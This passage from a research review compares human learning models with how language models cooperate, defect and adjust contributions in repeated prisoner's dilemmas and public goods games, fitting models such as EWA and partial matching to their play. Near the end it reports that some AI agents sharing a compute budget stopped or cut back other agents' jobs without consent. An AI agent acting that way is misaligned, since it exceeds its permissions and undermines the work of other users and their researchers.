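The likeness is weaker in other respects. A human teacher influences what a partner does later in the same relationship, while LOLA and Advantage Alignment influence how training changes the partner's weights. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues are closer to human teachers, because they influence a partner that adapts during the game. But sophisticated EWA assumes that adaptive players exist and keep learning regardless of what they are told, so it cannot predict that telling agents who their partner is would destroy cooperation. It is also a model of mixed populations, and Chong, Camerer and Ho's *A learning-based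 model of repeated games with incomplete information* divides even the long-term players into some who teach and some who are short-sighted. By contrast, the paired agents in most of these training experiments use identical algorithms.

No published study appears to have fitted sophisticated EWA, IRL-SG or any other human learning model to the training curves of neural networks in a social dilemma. Even without such a fit, IRL-SG predicts whether cooperation should rise or fall. In the game that Piche and colleagues used, ΔRD is 0.30 and the tipping point derived earlier is 20%, so a human group that starts with more cooperation than that should become more cooperative. In the game that Weis and colleagues used, with δ = 0.99, ΔRD is 0.32 and the tipping point is only 3%. Independent learners drifted to mutual defection in both games, although in the twelve-game comparison even Q-learners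 kept up some cooperation at a similar ΔRD.

IRL-SG's error probably doesn't come from the fixed length of the language models' games, which always lasted exactly ten rounds. Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they made the length random, and people playing games known to last eight or ten rounds learned to open with more cooperation. The error more likely comes, again, from the fixed reactions in IRL-SG. Independent policy-gradient learners can change those reactions, and nothing in their gradient preserves them once the partner has stopped responding.

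## Language models adapting within a game

The fine-tuning experiments in the last section lowered cooperation by changing language models' weights. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it can adjust to a partner only in context, by reading the results of the game so far. The record of a game played this way has the same form as a student's record in the laboratory, so researchers can fit human learning models to both.

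### What a good fit shows

A learning model such as EWA gives a probability for every choice, based on the rounds so far. Researchers choose the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, then usually test the fitted model on games they held back. They often report a normalised likelihood, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the choices the player made. Guessing at random scores 1/2 in a game with two options and 1/3 in a game with three.

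A learning model may fit a player's choices well only because the player rarely changes them. Sohail and colleagues had people and language models play 150 rounds of the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. As the employee, DeepSeek's chat model worked only 1.4% of the time. Of the candidate models, reinforcement learning fitted its choices best, and the published fit statistics imply that it gave those choices an average probability of about 95%. But a reference model with no learning reached about 94%. For people, the best model reached only about 54%.

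Sohail and colleagues also had each fitted model play the whole game using only the history it had generated, and compared its play with that of the real players.

| Player | Best-fitting model | Worked, observed | Worked, simulated | Switched, observed | Switched, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
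| DeepSeek, asked to predict first | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict first | Influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

The model that scored 95% on DeepSeek's choices simulated a player who works two thirds of the time. The simulated player's probability of working rose slowly over the rounds, while DeepSeek's stayed near zero, so the model predicted a drift that never happened. Predicting one round at a time hides this error because the real history corrects the model after every round. A forecast of drift toward defection must be made without that correction, as the IRL-SG forecasts for people were.

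Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own changed the best-fitting learning model from reinforcement learning to influence play, in which the player also estimates how its own move will affect the opponent's later moves. Influence play also fitted people best, and it fitted GPT-5 best without any special prompt. Ordinary EWA leaves out the player's effect on the opponent's later moves, which is a selfish player's only reason to cooperate in a repeated dilemma.

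Sohail and colleagues included two versions of EWA among the models they compared on rock-paper-scissors, and neither was the best model for any group. In the model that best fitted people and DeepSeek, the player works out how many steps ahead the opponent is reasoning and tries to go one step further. A related model of recursive reasoning ranked first for GPT-5, but only because the comparison penalized complexity. The two models fitted GPT-5 equally well on likelihood alone.

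The experimenter's choices can also affect the fitted parameters. Sohail and colleagues showed the language models only the last ten rounds, so earlier rounds could not directly influence a choice. A forgetting rate estimated from such data would partly reflect how many rounds the models were shown.

### Rock-paper-scissors against fifteen programs

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, looked for models of how language models learn, without assuming that language models learn as people do. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. They had four language models play the same game: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each game lasted up to 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each language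 model played 20 games against each of 15 computer programs, making 90,000 choices in all.

Seven of the programs followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move, 90% of the time. The other eight searched for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the next move they predicted. A player could exploit any of the programs by working out its rule.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of predicting moves. The simplest was the equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third. The second was an extended version of sophisticated EWA that keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. It also keeps a second set of attractions for the opponent to predict the opponent's next move. The third was a recurrent neural network, and the fourth was AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes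 and revises short computer programs. Here each program was a possible learning model with up to ten adjustable parameters, and the system favored programs that predicted well and were easy to understand.

The extended EWA predicted all five groups of players much better than the equilibrium did, but worse than the AlphaEvolve programs. Those programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the neural network did, and the other three groups better. EWA may have done worse than the programs because it had too many histories to learn about. If a game's 300 rounds were spread evenly over its 81 histories, each would come up fewer than four times, whereas most of the AlphaEvolve programs distinguish only nine histories.

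For each group, Wang and colleagues then examined the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best.

| Feature of the program | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of own moves depend on the previous round | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of the opponent's move depends on | Overall frequencies | Overall frequencies | Opponent's last move | Opponent's last two moves |
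| Learns from what other moves would have earned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To test whether one group's program could describe another group, the program's structure was kept and its parameters were refitted to the other group's choices. The human program still predicted each language model's choices significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people's choices worse than the human program did. People and language models therefore differ in more than how fast they learn. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, since swapping them lowered the likelihood by at most 0.017.

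These three models also won more often than people did against the programs with fixed rules. They found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B did worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long history.

The language models' more detailed tracking may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues presented the game. The models received a complete written record before every move, while people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. The human program also describes an average of hundreds of people, most of whom played a single game. If they used different rules, the average could look simpler than any one person's rule.

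The last row of the table gives the foregone-payoff weight w, which is zero in the human program and positive in the language models' programs. Camerer and Ho, however, usually estimated it at about 0.5 for people. The search favors simple programs, so it may have dropped a moderate weight from the human program because it did little to improve the predictions. Even if the difference is real, its implications for cooperation are unclear, because a high w undermines mutual cooperation when a player scores single actions but supports it when the player scores whole strategies.

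A bigger limitation is that rock-paper-scissors has no cooperative outcome. All five programs learn from immediate payoffs, and none considers how the player's own move might change the opponent's behavior. Used unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma, all of them, including the human program, would tend toward defection, because it has the higher payoff in the current round whatever the opponent is predicted to do. Yet people learn to cooperate in many repeated dilemmas. A program that describes people well in rock-paper-scissors can therefore predict their cooperation badly, and the same may be true for language models.

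### Similar averages, different learning

Even when people and language models choose an option about equally often, they may have learned in different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between the same two options 100 times, showing them after each choice what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky option paid 1 nine times out of ten and lost 10 otherwise, making it slightly worse on average. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%, so both seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss.

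But the models and people reacted to the loss differently. The models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, then returned to it as if nothing had happened. People reacted less strongly at first. They were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss, then gradually became more cautious. Across four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the prompt format, but only 67% of people's.

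The format of the prompt could change which rule fitted best. In a task with a rare gain, Horowitz and Plonsky compared GPT-4o mini with a rule that repeats a choice after a positive payoff and switches otherwise. The rule matched 92% of the model's choices when the history was presented as an ordinary chat, but only 44% when every prompt listed all past results. A learning rule fitted to a language model therefore describes how the model behaves with a particular prompt.

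A player who picks the option that would have had the higher payoff in the last round is using belief learning with a memory of one round. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player always defects after the first round, because defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Language models often cooperate for many rounds, so their learning in tasks without a partner is a poor predictor of how they play the dilemma.

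### Retaliation without learning

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4 and four other language models of its time in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with a known ending. Each player earned 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected, while a lone defector earned 10. GPT-4 never defected against another copy of itself or against a program that always cooperated. When a program defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in the other nine.

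This is what grim trigger would do, and it is much less forgiving than typical human play. In IRL-SG, people cooperate 35.5% of the time after a round in which only one player cooperated. GPT-4 was in that situation nine times in a row and never cooperated. Akata and colleagues changed the wording, the order of the options and the units of the payoffs, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version.

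Grim trigger explains every move in these games without any learning, although on a chart they would look like drift toward defection. EWA could also explain the nine defections, because each one earned 10 points.

Information in the prompt affected GPT-4 more than the partner's behavior did. When Akata and colleagues mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again. When they described the program's plan exactly (one defection, then constant cooperation), GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points. Nine rounds of experience alone had not led GPT-4 to try cooperating again. EWA does not describe how a sentence about the partner should change a player's attractions.

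They also had 195 people play against GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to predict the person's move before choosing its own slightly increased joint cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores in the dilemma.

### Whether cooperation responds to the payoffs

If the models of human learning also apply to language models, cooperation should fall as g or l rises. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. The payoffs were always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, but those for a lone defector and a lone cooperator varied.

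| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Across the games, Llama's choices matched human choices more closely than the equilibrium predictions did, while Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium than to people's. Llama also tended to cooperate less as the payoff for a lone defector rose and more as the payoff for a lone cooperator rose, as one would expect from g and l.

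The correlations are weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma than they seem. Only 25 of the 121 games are standard dilemmas, and in some of the others cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. A model can get a high correlation largely by distinguishing between these kinds of game. Each game lasts only one round, so δ is zero and ΔRD is negative in all 25 dilemmas, from −0.29 to −0.67. The experiment therefore can't show whether cooperation rises once ΔRD becomes positive.

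Llama's similarity to people also depended on how it gave its answers. When it had to reply with a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with logical or arithmetical errors. They had also revised the instructions until the models gave plausible answers. Llama can respond to payoffs as people do in this setup, but it may not when an ordinary user asks for a quick decision.

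Another test is to multiply all the payoffs by the same factor, which leaves g, l and ΔRD unchanged. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, double those of the running example, and multiplied them by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs, and that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. The pooled laboratory data on people show no significant effect of rescaling.

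EWA would predict some effect of scale, because multiplying every payoff by ten is the same as multiplying the player's sensitivity λ by ten. But the direction of the effect in this experiment is uncertain, because Huynh and colleagues label option A as defection, although A is the cooperative choice in their baseline payoff table. Their table for the smallest payoffs also has two entries reversed, and if the models saw that version, they weren't playing a prisoner's dilemma.

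### Continuation and changing partners

In an early study, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't adjust its play when they varied δ, the probability that the game would continue. It didn't change its behavior in a known last round either.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated a 2005 human experiment with six somewhat newer models. Each player received 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 100 and a lone cooperator 10, so g is 1.17 and l is 0.83. Some games continued with probability δ after each round, while others had a known length equal to the expected length of the games with random endings.

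| δ | Expected rounds | ΔRD | People, random ending | People, known ending | IRL-SG, opening move without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.67 | 9% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.17 | 27% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.08 | 38% | 21% | 46% |

People cooperated more when the ending was random, even though the games had the same expected length. The last column gives the IRL-SG formula's result for these values of ΔRD with the experience term set to zero. This is the natural prediction for a language model that starts every supergame in a new conversation, since it has no experience of earlier ones. The prediction covers only the opening move, while the human figures cover all rounds.

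Zheng and colleagues conclude that the language models, like people, cooperate more when future interaction is possible. They also found that the models apply their rules more rigidly than people do and respond less to changes in the game. ΔRD correctly predicts the direction of the first effect, but so would any measure that rises with δ. A stronger test would also vary g and l and include values of ΔRD well above zero.

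Changing partners should matter too, because a player can't reward or punish someone it won't meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds with either a fixed or a changing partner. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones.

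The models showed no comparable fall. Cooperation went from 93% to 88% for Google's Gemma and rose from 28% to 50% for Microsoft's Phi. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Llama also cooperated more when told that its partner would change. However, Gao and Raffo didn't re-match the models. The "changing" partner was a single model without memory, so the experiment mostly tests whether an agent responds to being told about new partners.

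Qwen's perfect cooperation is also hard to reconcile with the results of Cera Palatsi and colleagues, in which the same 7-billion-parameter model stayed close to the equilibrium. The two studies used games of different lengths and prompted the model differently. Gao and Raffo asked for a one-letter answer and told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, whereas Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it to reason before answering.

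None of this measures drift between supergames. To measure it, a researcher could keep one conversation going through twenty or thirty supergames, with random endings and new partners, and compare the model's opening moves early and late. The New York payoffs with R = 40 would suit this test, because people learned to defect at δ = 1/2 and to cooperate at δ = 3/4. If a language model learns from its context as people learn from experience, its opening cooperation should fall at δ = 1/2 and rise at δ = 3/4. As a control, the researcher could start a new conversation for each supergame, and opening cooperation should then stay flat at both values of δ.

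### Newer models and extended reasoning

Newer models are better at finding patterns in an opponent's play. Zheng and colleagues also had their six models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. People beat the first program by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The language models beat the first by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4. In Wang and colleagues' study, which used data collected in late 2025, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people.

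Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped less consistently. Zheng and colleagues tested two models from each of three developers, one with extended reasoning and one without.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | First program, without and with | Second program, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1 | +12.3, +5.3 | −6.3, −6.0 |
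| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | 0.0, +6.0 | −1.0, +0.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | −3.7, +7.0 | −5.7, −20.3 |

The figures are average wins minus losses. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-V3 against the first program and much worse against the second. The two are also different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these gaps.

Models that are better at finding patterns don't consistently cooperate more or less. In Affonso's data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, while cooperation fell among OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated 39% to 40% of the time, and its four frontier models 69% to 72%. Extended reasoning made little difference in the closest comparison, where Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and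 its "thinking" version 26.5%. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation did.

All 25 models faced the same dilemma payoffs as the running example, so g and l can't explain why average cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models. This range is nearly as wide as the 8% to 89% found for people across twelve different games. For people, ΔRD accounts for much of the variation between games. Predicting how much a language model will cooperate also requires knowing which model it is.

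## Falling contributions in groups of people and of AI agents

In the two-player dilemma, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a larger group this also hurts everyone who cooperated. Economists usually study cooperation in groups with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pot. When people play it repeatedly, their contributions fall, and this decline is one of the best-documented cases of human drift toward defection.

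### The game and the decline

In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round. If player i contributes c_i tokens, that player earns

π_i = 20 − c_i + 0.4·(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).

Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total and the contributor has a net loss of 0.6. Everyone earns 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and a lone full contributor earns 8. On the scale used for the two-player dilemma, where 20 becomes 0 and 32 becomes 1, 44 becomes 2 and 8 becomes −1. Both g and l are therefore 1, so contributing lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do.

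*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) investigates why contributions decline. In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich played ten rounds in groups of four, which were reshuffled after every round. Contributions averaged 8 tokens at first and then fell by about 0.64 tokens per round, declining in all six sessions. *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes that, in social dilemma experiments more generally, cooperation rarely disappears altogether.

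### Matching others only in part

Fischbacher and Gächter argue that most people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. To measure this, they had each student fill in a table stating how many tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. The answers could determine real payments. About 55% of students contributed more when others did, and 23% contributed nothing whatever the others did. On average, the tables followed the line

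contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average.

If the others gave 10 tokens each, the average student would therefore give about 5.2.

During the ten rounds, the students also stated what they expected the others to contribute. Their expectations changed gradually:

new belief = 0.569 × old belief + 0.415 × the others' last contribution + 0.118.

They contributed amounts between their table entries and what they believed others would contribute. With the average table, the fitted rule gives a contribution of roughly 0.77 × belief − 0.24.

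Suppose that everyone follows these rules and expects 10 tokens from the others in round one. They contribute 7.4 tokens, find that the others gave less than expected, and lower their expectation to 8.9. They then contribute 6.6 tokens in round two, 5.8 in round three and 2.5 in round ten. The fall is close to the one in the experiment, even though nobody in this example has learned anything about payoffs or changed how they respond to others.

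If people contributed as much as they expected others to, contributions would hardly change. Group members who expected and contributed 8 tokens would expect 7.99 in the next round. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions stayed stable when players fully matched what they expected from others, but declined when they matched only part of it, even when no player was a pure free rider.

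### Learning from one's own payoffs

In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) argue instead that contributions fall because people start out mistaken about how to earn the most and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

For example, suppose the other three players contribute 24 tokens in total. A player who contributes 10 earns 10 + 0.4 × 34, or 23.6. If the player contributes 5 in the next round and the others don't change, the payoff rises to 26.6. A player who repeats whatever earned more will then keep contributing less.

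The player can easily miss that cutting back raises their earnings, because the others' contributions also vary. If the others' total happens to drop by more than 7.5 tokens in the second round, the player earns less after cutting back and may conclude that cutting back was a mistake. This could explain why contributions take many rounds to decline.

Learning from payoffs also suggests where the decline should be slow. If each token returned 0.8 instead of 0.4, a player who gave 5 fewer tokens would gain only 1, and a drop of 1.25 tokens in the others' total would cancel that gain. With more players, the total also varies more, which makes the gain harder to notice. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* used data from 237 published games to test how fast each of the two explanations predicts contributions will decline, and the results favored learning from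 payoffs.

In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), such a player has a foregone-payoff weight w near zero. A player with w = 1 would work out after any round that each token it contributed would have earned 0.6 more if kept, and so could learn almost at once to contribute nothing.

Not every rule that learns from payoffs produces the human decline, however. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, simulated Roth and Erev's reinforcement rule in the four-player game. Contributions fell by only 3% of the endowment over ten rounds, whereas under a model of conditional cooperation they fell from 48% to 7%. One likely reason is that every payoff in this game is positive, so the rule reinforces contributing as well as keeping tokens. A learner with an aspiration level might reduce its contributions faster.

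### Observations that separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions about several experiments.

| Experiment | Partial matching predicts | Learning from payoffs predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fill in the contribution table after ten rounds instead of before | Same answers | Lower contributions | Same answers |
| The same people start the game again | Contributions can recover | Contributions stay low | Contributions recover |
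| People play with computer players that contribute at random | No continuing decline | Decline | Decline |
| People see either their own payoffs or the others' contributions | Decline when they see contributions | Decline when they see payoffs | Payoff information drives the decline |

Fischbacher and Gächter ran the table task before the game in half of their sessions and after it in the other half. Playing ten rounds first did not significantly change the answers. Fourteen students filled in only zeros when the task came before the game, and 18 did so when it came after. In 1988, the economist James Andreoni found that cooperation resumed when the game was restarted. People who had learned that contributing loses money would probably not forget it at a restart.

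Partial matching has difficulty explaining the other two results. Random computer players don't reduce their contributions over time, so a partial matcher who came to expect 10 tokens from them would settle at contributing about 7.4. But *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* found that people playing with them still learned to contribute less, even in groups of 12 and in games where each token returned 0.8.

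*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated information about payoffs from information about others' contributions, with 616 participants. This is probably the best test of the four, because standard experiments show people both, and either could cause the decline. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West also found that conditional cooperation disappeared when they made the consequences of cooperating clearer. But Fischbacher and Gächter's students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start, and most of them still partly matched others' contributions.

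People probably both learn from their payoffs and match what others contribute. Learning from payoffs seems to account for more of the decline in contributions, but it can't by itself explain why they recover after a restart. The difference matters for predicting AI agents' behavior because an agent might do only one of these.

### More players and the basin of always-defect

Most public goods experiments last a known number of rounds or change who is in each group, so self-interested players have little reason to cooperate conditionally. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* instead uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ends at random and extends it to more than two players. A cooperator earns the full reward only if everyone else cooperates, and one defector reduces that reward as much as several would.

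When g and l are equal, as in these experiments, the two-player formula for the size of the basin of attraction of AllD simplifies to

(1−δ)g/δ.

In a larger group, cooperating is worthwhile if the probability that all the others use grim trigger is at least this high. With N players, let each of the other N−1 use grim trigger independently with probability p. All of them do so with probability p^(N−1), and the basin size becomes

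p* = [(1−δ)g/δ]^(1/(N−1)).

At δ = 3/4 and g = 1, the required probability is one third, so two players each need to be about 33% confident in the other. In a group of four, each player needs to be about 69% confident in each of the other three, since 0.69 cubed is about one third.

Players might instead expect either all of the others to cooperate or none of them to, in which case group size would make no difference. To test both versions, Boczoń, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson had 252 students in Pittsburgh play 20 supergames each at δ = 3/4. They chose the values of g so that adding players could exactly offset a weaker temptation to defect. The cooperation rates below come from the last five supergames.

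| g and l | Players | Basin, others independent | Basin, others alike | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 1/9 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79% | 41% |
| 1/9 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 36% | 19% |

The version in which the others act alike fails, because group size clearly matters. The independent version predicts later rounds fairly well. In those rounds, the two games with a basin of 0.33 have similar cooperation rates, although one has twice as many players. The independent version predicts opening moves less well, because people seem to base them more on the temptation to defect than on the number of players.

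The two-player ΔRD has no term for group size. In the ten-player game, ΔRD is 0.57, and people cooperated in only 19% of later rounds. At nearly the same ΔRD, people in the twelve-game comparison cooperated 88% of the time.

When the group size changed halfway through a session, people moving from two players to four kept cooperating at first, but their cooperation in the opening round gradually fell to 17%. Among people moving from four players to two, cooperation rose at once from 18% to 60%. People therefore respond immediately to a safer game as well as learning from experience. In the game where g is 1, letting groups of four chat beforehand also raised later cooperation from below 1% to 80%.

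A 2023 draft of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* adds that learning algorithms like those used in pricing studies reproduced the human results in the long run, including those for larger groups. This is more optimistic than Kasberger and colleagues' finding that Q-learners mostly cooperated less than people when re-matched within groups of ten. But those Q-learners still played in pairs, so the finding is about changing partners, not larger groups.

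### Contributions by groups of language models

Some reasoning models contribute much less than other language models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, in a one-round game. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and o1 20%. When GPT-4o was made to reason in 15 steps, its rate dropped to 33%. Extended thinking lowered the rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less, from 99% to 93%. Because the game had only one round, these results show differences in models' initial contributions, not drift.

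Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing almost all the time. All-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout, so they defected often but did not drift toward defection.

Drift appeared in the mixed groups. In those with two agents of each model, GPT-4o's contributions started at 95% and fell, while o1's started at 20% and rose. The group average went from 57.5% to below 50%. If every agent had fully matched the others' last average, the group average would have stayed at 57.5%, so the fall looks like partial matching. The agents could also have been learning from payoffs, since GPT-4o earned less than the o1 agents in its group. The steady cooperation in all-GPT-4o groups doesn't rule this out, because agents that almost never keep their endowment have little chance to learn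 that keeping it earns more.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven identical agents at a time over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Among the reasoning models, only o1-mini's contributions fell to zero over time. OpenAI's o3-mini kept contributing roughly half its endowment at low and medium reasoning effort. At high effort, it swung between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview, but each of these two results comes from a single run.

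The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in the experiment on which this game was based. However, people mostly used the option to punish, while the models mostly rewarded.

Bin Tareaf's experiment is closer to the one in which people's contributions decline. He had open models with up to 32 billion parameters play ten rounds in groups of four for the standard payoffs. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment for five of the eleven models with complete results, along with the human values he used for comparison.

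| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Eight of the eleven models started close to the human level but none finished close to it, so a comparison of the first round alone would have missed the difference for most of them. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount, and only Qwen3 32B contributed less.

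Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family of models. In groups of four playing ten rounds, contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the human data for the same game, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

Teo also asked the models how much they would contribute at different average contributions by the others, as Fischbacher and Gächter had asked their students. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on the sampling temperature. The Zurich students gave 0.425 more on average. The model therefore only partly matched increases in the others' contributions, yet contributions didn't fall. Teo concludes that the models can respond to a given contribution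 but don't revise their expectations as the game goes on.

A group's starting point may also explain the decline. If each member contributes a + k × the others' last average, the group moves toward a/(1−k). With the students' average table, this is only 1.7 tokens, so contributions that start at 8 fall. If a were 5 and k were 0.55, they would rise from 8 toward 11. Partial matching therefore predicts a decline only when a group starts above its resting point. Predicting the direction of a language model's drift would require measuring a as well as k.

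*When Agents Lie* (2026) gives payoffs for each round of a ten-round public goods game, where higher average payoffs imply higher contributions. The Llama agents' payoffs fell from 5.99 to 5.21, mostly in the first three rounds. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07. GPT's rose from 5.12 to 5.50 in the second round, then declined to about 5.0. The Llama agents' contributions fell as people's do, but those of Llama 3.1 8B rose in Bin Tareaf's experiment, so knowing a model's family is evidently not enough to predict whether its contributions will fall.

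None of these experiments separates matching from payoff-based learning, though the two would be easier to separate in language models than in people. A researcher could remove either the payoffs or the others' contributions from the record the agents read, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did for people, and see in which version contributions still decline. Announcing a restart within the same conversation would be a second test.

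### Shared resources and larger teams

More recent work has put agents in realistic tasks, where failures to coordinate can look like defection. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave teams of 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, a shared overnight budget of computing tokens that was too small for all their jobs. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, all much newer than those in the public goods experiments.

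With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of 4 acted at some point, compared with 10% in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Each episode covered a single night, so these figures don't show whether agents act less as they gain experience. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop. An inactive agent is not a free rider, because it takes nothing from the shared budget and leaves its own user's work undone.

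The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with this interference usually produced more valuable work than others of the same scenario. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection lowers the group's total payoff, so these actions don't fit the model well. A lack of coordination fits better, since adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every team size.

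*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows a similar problem in groups of nine agents with up to eight jobs to complete. With the model Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different private number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The total number of requests for option A was almost identical whether the numbers were shared or different, so different numbers helped by stopping the agents from all making the same choice, not by making them less greedy.

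Such similarity could change how group size affects cooperation. Boczoń and colleagues estimated from people's behavior that their beliefs about the other players were only slightly correlated, which is why larger groups found cooperation so much riskier. Copies of one model reading the same prompt may act much more alike. If so, adding copies would hardly change the chance that all the others cooperate, and the formula that failed for people could work for these copies. Adding agents built on different models would bring back the risk that at least one defects.
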